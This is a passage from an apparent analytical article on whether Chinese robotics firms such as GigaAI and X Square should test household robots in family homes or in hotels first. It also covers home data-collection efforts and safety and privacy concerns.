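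However, a robot that has mastered hotel beds may still be unable to work in a child's bedroom. Xu Huazhe, a Tsinghua University professor and robotics entrepreneur, told Fang and colleagues that homes are the best place to develop general intelligence because they are so messy and varied. Xu was comparing homes with factories, where robots repeat the same few movements. The case for homes over hotels and serviced flats is weaker, because those have some of the same variety.

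GigaAI's case for entering homes now is similar. Zhu argues that laboratories are too controlled to reproduce households, which are unpredictable and always changing. Ye told Fang and colleagues that the surroundings, the tasks and the family's habits all vary, and that making a robot safe for ordinary families takes long testing in real settings. This is a good reason to test in homes before selling robots to families, but it doesn't show that homes should come before hotels. A robot could make hotel beds for a year and then start testing with families.

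The choice also depends on whether developers can get data from homes without sending robots there. Index is one attempt. Chen Yihao, who runs an industrial training centre for robots in Zhejiang, has people wear light sensors while they do housework, and plans to collect 600,000 hours of recordings in 2026. Such recordings need careful supervision. When Zhou Xinghao's company let people record themselves at home, some pretended to clean tidy rooms or folded the same shirt ten times, and its engineers judged nearly 90% of the data unusable. Even good recordings of people can't show where a particular robot will get stuck, which is the main thing X Square learns from its visits.

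The risks are a reason to take a slower approach. Liu points out that an older person, a child or a pet can enter the robot's working area at any moment. Liu also wants household robots to process images on the device wherever possible and collect only what a task requires, which would limit how much a company could learn from each home.

GigaAI's plan for the S1 is closer to Huang's than the argument suggests. The company began in a model apartment and a housing development for workers, and scheduled the families for later. X Square took its robot into family homes sooner, but sent a cleaner to finish the work and an engineer to watch the robot. The reports on GigaAI's planned trial don't mention engineers staying in the homes. Supervising 100 robots with one engineer per home would take 100 engineers per shift.
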